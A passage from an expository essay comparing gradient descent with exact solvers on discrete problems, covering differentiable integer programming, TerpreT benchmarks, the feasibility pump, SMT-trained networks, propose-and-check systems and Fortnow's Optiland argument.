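Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Integer Linear Programming*, give an example with two choices. The goal is to minimise −5x₁ − 4x₂, where each variable is 0 or 1 and at most one of them can be 1. The best answer is (1, 0), with a value of −5, and the next best is (0, 1), with −4. Let p and q be the probabilities that x₁ and x₂ are 1. Both are 1 with probability pq, so with a penalty of 20 for breaking the rule, the expected loss is

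−5p − 4q + 20pq

At p = 0 and q = 1, raising p increases the loss at a rate of 15 and lowering q increases it at a rate of 4, so this point, the second-best answer, is a spurious local minimum. With small steps, gradient descent ends there whenever q starts more than 0.05 above p, which is true of about 45 per cent of the possible starting points. Geng and colleagues minimised this function from 20 random starts, and 11 runs ended at the wrong answer.

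If the choices are independent, the exact expected loss is linear in each probability separately, so rounding the probabilities one at a time, each to whichever of 0 and 1 gives the lower loss, never raises the loss. But the exact expectation is often impractical to compute, since the number of combinations doubles with each two-way choice. A method that needs less computation is to calculate the probability that each output is correct and add up the negative logarithms, as if the outputs were independent. This can create minima where some of the choice probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1.

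Suppose four bits in a row should all be equal, and the first is known to be 0. Gradient descent has wrongly become certain that the third and fourth are 1, and the second is 1 with probability p. The second bit agrees with the first with probability 1 − p and with the third with probability p, so the loss is

−log(1 − p) − log p

This is lowest at p = ½, where it is about 1.39. Rounding p to 0 or 1 leaves the second bit different from one of its neighbours.

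The real mistake is in the third and fourth bits, but gradient descent can't correct it with small changes. Lowering the third bit's probability from 1 to 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, because that bit now sometimes disagrees with the fourth. Even if p moves too, the loss on the other side falls by only about 0.0001. The row 0, ½, 1, 1 is therefore a spurious local minimum, and rounding the ½ either way gives a wrong answer.

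### The parity chain

In *TERPRET*, Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues (2016) tested gradient descent on a ring of K such bits. The first bit is 0 and every neighbouring pair must have even parity, so the only solution is all 0s. A person could find it by going round the ring once. Gradient descent can instead form islands of 1s with a ½ at each edge. They show that at least 2^((K−1)/2) stationary points of this kind exist, or about 46,000 for 32 bits.

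The table gives the percentage of runs that found the solution. The tuned runs used techniques such as adding noise to the gradient and giving a bonus for uncertainty early in training. They covered 100 random combinations of settings, with ten runs for each.

| Length of ring | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 100 | 53 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned, best settings | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 0 |
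| Tuned, average | 84 | 42 | 21 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The 80 per cent result at length 64 is an anomaly. It came from one combination of settings under which the starting point hardly mattered, so the successful runs all followed nearly the same path.

Here each pair of neighbours provides a clear signal, but different parts of the ring settle on incompatible answers before the signals can spread. This failure differs from the one in the previous section, where the gradient hardly depended on the hidden parity.

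### The same tasks for four methods

TerpreT is a programming language for describing such searches. A user describes what a program may contain and how a computer would run it, leaving blanks for the unknown parts. TerpreT then translates the same description for gradient descent, the ILP solver Gurobi, the SMT solver Z3, and Sketch, a system that uses a constraint solver to fill the blanks in a partly written program. An SMT solver extends a SAT solver to handle statements about arithmetic and other data.

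Gaunt and colleagues set twelve tasks, each specified by 5 to 16 input-output examples. The solvers had one attempt at each task, with a limit of four hours. Plain gradient descent had 20 random starts, and the tuned version had up to 2,400. The table shows seven of the tasks, with the success rate for gradient descent and the time in seconds for the other methods. A dash means the method failed.

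| Task | Possible programs | Plain gradient descent | Best tuned settings | ILP | SMT | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invert the bits on a tape | 10⁴ | 100% | 100% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Subtract 1 from a binary number | 10⁹ | 5% | 25% | 192 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Add three bits with a circuit | 10¹³ | – | – | 38 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Add two 2-bit numbers with a circuit | 10²² | – | – | 13,077 | 174 | 355 |
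| Look up an array entry, in assembly code | 10¹³ | 20% | 90% | 3.6 | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| Subtract 1 from every array entry | 10¹⁹ | – | 5% | – | – | 559 |
| Look up an entry in a linked list | 10³³ | – | – | – | – | 5,493 |

Sketch solved all twelve tasks, the ILP and SMT solvers eight each, and gradient descent six. Gradient descent solved one task that neither the ILP nor the SMT solver could, although only one run in 20 succeeded even with the best settings. It did worst on circuits. None of the 2,400 runs found the three-bit adder, which has just five gates, while the SMT solver found it in two seconds. With five times as many training steps, three runs succeeded.

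Gaunt and colleagues made the test harder than necessary for gradient descent by allowing only the smallest number of gates or lines that could solve each task. Gradient descent did better when they relaxed this limit, just as it does when neural networks have surplus parameters. For a circuit that computes "not both", 36 per cent of random starts succeeded with two gates and two wires, and 60 per cent with three of each. Extra gates and wires also helped with the three-bit adder, without clearly increasing the expected time to a solution. For the constraint solvers, larger problems generally took longer.

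Later work used networks with far more spare capacity. In 2022 Felix Petersen and colleagues trained networks in which every node is a mixture of the 16 possible two-input logic gates. After training, each node keeps only its most probable gate. A 2024 version with 61 million gates classified about 86 per cent of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. So gradient descent can find useful circuits, provided that they are very large and some errors are acceptable.

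Rounding remained a problem even for logic gate networks. In 2025 Shakir Yousefi and colleagues reported that almost half of such a network could go unused and that accuracy dropped when each mixture of gates was replaced with a single gate. They removed 98 per cent of this drop by adding random noise to the choice of gates during training and using only one gate per node in the forward pass, so that the network relied less on mixtures.

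### Learning to solve integer programs

DiffILO, a method that Geng and colleagues propose for integer linear programs (ILPs), applies the same relaxation to a family of similar problems. It represents each ILP as a graph that links each variable to the constraints it appears in. A graph neural network, which passes information along these links, outputs the probability that each variable is 1. The loss is the expected objective plus a penalty for the expected violation of the constraints. Earlier methods trained networks to imitate a conventional solver's solutions. DiffILO doesn't need those solutions, which made its training 13.2 times faster on average.

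Geng and colleagues tested it on three standard problems, with 240 training instances and 100 test instances of each. They sampled 30 solutions per test instance. On average, 99.4 per cent of the solutions satisfied every constraint for combinatorial auctions and 97.1 per cent did for independent sets, but only 50.8 per cent did for set covering, where the goal is to cover every element of a set at the lowest cost.

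They also used the samples to guide conventional solvers. The table shows the average objective value for set covering. Lower is better, and the best known average is 86.45. The Predict-and-Search method imitates a solver's solutions.

| Method | After 10 seconds | After 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi alone | 1,031.4 | 86.5 |
| Gurobi with Predict-and-Search | 131.9 | 125.3 |
| Gurobi with DiffILO | 95.7 | 86.5 |
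| SCIP alone | 96.2 | 86.9 |
| SCIP with DiffILO | 94.2 | 86.6 |

DiffILO's tenfold improvement over Gurobi at ten seconds is mostly due to Gurobi's slow start on these instances. SCIP, another solver, reached almost the same objective value without any learning. After 1,000 seconds, DiffILO made almost no difference to Gurobi's results. DiffILO clearly beat Predict-and-Search, whose predictions confined the solver to a region without good solutions.

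### An incorrect gradient

In January 2026 Thanawat Sornwanee showed that DiffILO does not follow the gradient of its stated loss. The mismatch comes from how DiffILO estimates the penalty for violating constraints. It samples a 0 or 1 for each variable and uses these values to check whether a constraint is violated. If it is, DiffILO computes the derivative using a smooth approximation of the samples. Geng and colleagues had stated as a theorem that the average of these derivatives is the gradient of the average loss.

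*Differentiable Integer Programming is not Differentiable* (Sornwanee, 2026) gives a simple counterexample to that reasoning. Let ε be a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and let the loss be p when ε is below p and 0 otherwise. The average loss is p × p = p², which has a slope of 2p. But the derivative of an individual sample is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average is p, half the true slope. The missing half comes from samples whose loss jumps from 0 to p as p increases past ε. The same kind of jump occurs in DiffILO whenever a constraint changes from satisfied to violated.

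With one variable, DiffILO's average update is the gradient of a different loss from the stated one. Sornwanee suggests that this unintended loss may be better. For example, suppose the constraint is x ≤ 0.95, so that only x = 0 is allowed. The stated loss is lowest when p is about 0.67, where two thirds of the samples break the constraint. DiffILO's actual update always moves p towards 0.

With two or more variables, the average update may not be the gradient of any loss. A gradient's first entry must change with q at the same rate as its second entry changes with p, and in general the average update doesn't meet this condition. The usual guarantee that small steps reduce a loss therefore no longer applies.

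The measured scores don't depend on the theorem, so they remain valid. In the two-variable example above, DiffILO reached the best answer in all 20 runs, while the true gradient did so in only nine. Sornwanee's formula may explain why. Near the wrong answer, (0, 1), DiffILO's update includes only about 0.193 of the penalty for raising p. With a penalty of 20, that is about 3.9, which is less than the gain of 5, so p rises and the search escapes. By the same formula, a penalty of 30 would trap the search, so DiffILO's success depends partly on choosing a suitable penalty.

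### Greedy methods and independent sets

Researchers dispute whether graph neural networks beat simple classical methods, particularly for the maximum independent set problem, where the goal is to choose as many points in a network as possible with no links between them. In 2022 Martin Schuetz and colleagues trained a graph neural network to minimise a relaxed loss that subtracts 1 for each chosen point and adds a penalty for each link between chosen points. They reported that it matched or beat existing solvers on problems with up to millions of variables.

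Maria Chiara Angelini and Federico Ricci-Tersenghi replied that a greedy algorithm finds larger sets in much less time. The algorithm repeatedly takes the point with the fewest remaining links and deletes its neighbours. Schuetz and colleagues answered that their method was general-purpose and used a basic network not designed for this problem.

A row of three points, with links from the middle one to each end, shows how the relaxed loss can mislead. If the penalty is 2, the loss is

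−a − b − c + 2ab + 2bc

where b is the probability of choosing the middle point. Choosing only the middle point gives −1, and from there the loss rises if a or c increases or b decreases. This is a spurious local minimum, since choosing both ends gives −2. The greedy algorithm avoids it because each end has one link and the middle has two.

In a broader comparison in 2025, Yikai Wu, Haoyu Zhao and Sanjeev Arora found that KaMIS, a specialised classical solver for maximum independent set, consistently beat the leading learned methods while running on a single processor, even on the kinds of random graphs those methods had trained on. Some learned methods often failed to beat the greedy algorithm. So far, there is little evidence that gradient descent on a relaxed loss is the better choice for this problem.

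### The feasibility pump

The feasibility pump, a widely used integer programming method from 2005, is a form of gradient descent. It searches for any whole-number solution that satisfies the constraints. It first solves the relaxation, which allows fractions, and rounds the result. If the rounded point breaks a constraint, the pump finds the closest point that is feasible in the relaxation, rounds again, and repeats.

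In the packing problem from earlier sections, the relaxation takes all of the first item and 0.8 of the second. Rounding selects both items, which together weigh 11 kilograms and exceed the 10-kilogram limit. The closest point within the limit takes all of the second item and five sixths of the first, which rounds to the same two items. The pump is now stuck in a cycle, and the usual remedy is to change some entries at random.

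*The Differentiable Feasibility Pump* (Cacciola, Forel and colleagues, 2024) shows that the feasibility pump's steps are gradient descent on the costs in the relaxation's objective. The loss measures how far the relaxed solution is from whole numbers. Its true gradient is useless because the solution stays the same for most small changes in cost and then jumps. *CombOptNet* (2021) describes the same problem for integer programs. The 2024 paper therefore approximates the gradient by assuming that raising a variable's cost by 1 lowers that variable by 1. With a step size of 1 and a suitable term to limit the costs, each update sets the cost to −1 for variables above ½ and to 1 for the rest. Minimising that cost is the same as finding the point of the relaxation closest to the rounded solution.

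This view led to improvements. The original pump failed to find a solution within 1,000 rounds on 28 of 125 standard instances. A loss that squares each variable's distance from the nearest whole number cut the failures to 21 and the share of rounds that needed a random change from 44 to 25 per cent. Combining this loss with a penalty for violated constraints cut the failures to 20. Cacciola and colleagues chose the settings on the same instances, which could exaggerate the gain, but every setting they list for the squared loss had fewer failures than the original pump.

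A more principled gradient estimate did much worse. It averages the solutions for randomly changed costs, and because each sample requires solving another linear program, Cacciola and colleagues used only one sample per step. With this estimate, the original pump failed on 98 instances. Every version also relies on an exact solver for the relaxation at each step, so its success is only partly due to gradient descent.

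### Training a network with a solver

The reverse experiment is to train a neural network, a task at which gradient descent excels, with a constraint solver. *Can you train a neural network using an SMT solver?* (2018) describes an attempt that treated the weights as blanks in a program and the training examples as constraints. For "exclusive or", the solver found whole-number weights for a network with two hidden nodes. It also proved that no network without a hidden layer could compute the function with whole-number weights, which gradient descent could not have shown.

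The next network classified 40 CIFAR-10 photographs, reduced to 8 × 8 greyscale pixels, as cats or aeroplanes. After 35 minutes the solver had found weights that classified 95 per cent correctly, and had proved that no other weights or layout within the search limits could do better.

The largest network had 64 inputs, two hidden layers of 32 nodes and ten outputs, with 3,392 one-bit weights in total. GPT-3 has about 50 million times as many weights. Fitting 100 handwritten digits perfectly took seven days, and the network then classified only 15 per cent of new digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. With a simpler kind of node and the easier task of telling one digit from the rest, the solver could use 250 examples. Training came close to its best accuracy in about 15 minutes, and some of the networks classified more than 75 per cent of new digits correctly.

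The main obstacle was that the solver needs every training example at once, and each example adds another copy of the network's calculations to the constraints. SGD can process a small batch and then discard it. The solver also searched for a perfect fit or a proof that no better one exists, which practitioners rarely need. But Sketch, which uses the same kind of search, easily beat gradient descent on problems where it had to fit only a handful of examples exactly.

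### Proposing and checking

Many systems now combine the two approaches. Gradient descent trains a model on a smooth loss, such as the cross-entropy of its next-word predictions, and the trained model proposes discrete candidates. A separate program then checks the candidates, so the discrete problem itself doesn't need a gradient.

A short version of *TerpreT*, by Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2016), cites DeepCoder, in which a neural network predicts from examples of inputs and outputs which functions the program is likely to contain. A conventional search tries those functions first. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaCode went further and wrote whole programs for programming contests. It generated up to a million candidates per problem and eliminated about 99 per cent of them by running them on the example tests.

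A checker can make an unreliable model useful. If each proposal is correct with probability 1 in 1,000, independently of the others, then 5,000 proposals include a correct one more than 99 per cent of the time. If the probability is 1 in 10³⁰, no practical number of proposals is likely to include a correct one. The model therefore has to narrow the search most of the way, and the checker rejects the incorrect proposals that remain.

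Mathematical proof suits this approach because programs such as Lean can check every step. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 model-produced manuscripts on 372 open problems. They included a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central question about how well algorithms can approximate hard problems, with a version in Lean. According to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), the model solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it was given.

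A checker can only test what someone has written down. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points out that if a theorem is mistranslated into Lean, Lean can verify a different theorem from the intended one. Example tests are weaker still, because a program can pass all of them and fail on the next input. Sketch therefore searches for an input on which its candidate program fails, adds that input to the examples and tries again.

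### Optiland

Lance Fortnow argues that learning and modern solvers together provide much of what people once hoped a proof that P = NP would bring. If a fast algorithm showed that P = NP, a computer could quickly find any solution it could quickly check, including schedules, designs and proofs of reasonable length. It could also break most codes. In Computational Complexity's *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (2021), Fortnow describes a world he calls Optiland, where computers solve many of the hardest NP-complete problems in practice but cryptography still works.

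In his 2022 article on the subject, he listed a task that seemed far off: having an AI system fill in the details of one of his informal proofs and verify it. By November 2026, models were finding new proofs themselves. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he asks what, apart from code-breaking, P = NP would let anyone do that they can't already do by other means.

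The argument concerns the problems people want to solve rather than worst cases. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) explains that P ≠ NP could be true even if solvers and neural networks handled every instance that matters in practice. Conversely, P = NP could be true even if the algorithm were too slow to use.

The argument also credits learning with some of the success of exact solvers. *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) says NP-completeness is no longer a reason to give up, because good tools now exist for many NP-complete problems. Most of those tools are exact solvers, and the experiments above suggest that gradient descent would be a poor replacement for them.

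Some hard instances matter in practice. One reader of Fortnow's 2021 post mentioned a SAT formula with fewer than 10,000 variables whose solution would break AES, a widely used cipher. That formula is small by engineering standards, but cryptographers design ciphers so that no part of the key is easy to find separately, which removes the partial answers that gradient descent uses to make progress.

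Fortnow also acknowledges that his argument doesn't explain why neural networks work, and he gives this as one reason to doubt that anyone will soon prove P ≠ NP. Such a proof would have to show, among other things, that no reasonably sized network, whatever its weights, can solve a problem like finding a large group of mutual friends. Researchers don't yet understand the limits of neural networks well enough to show that.
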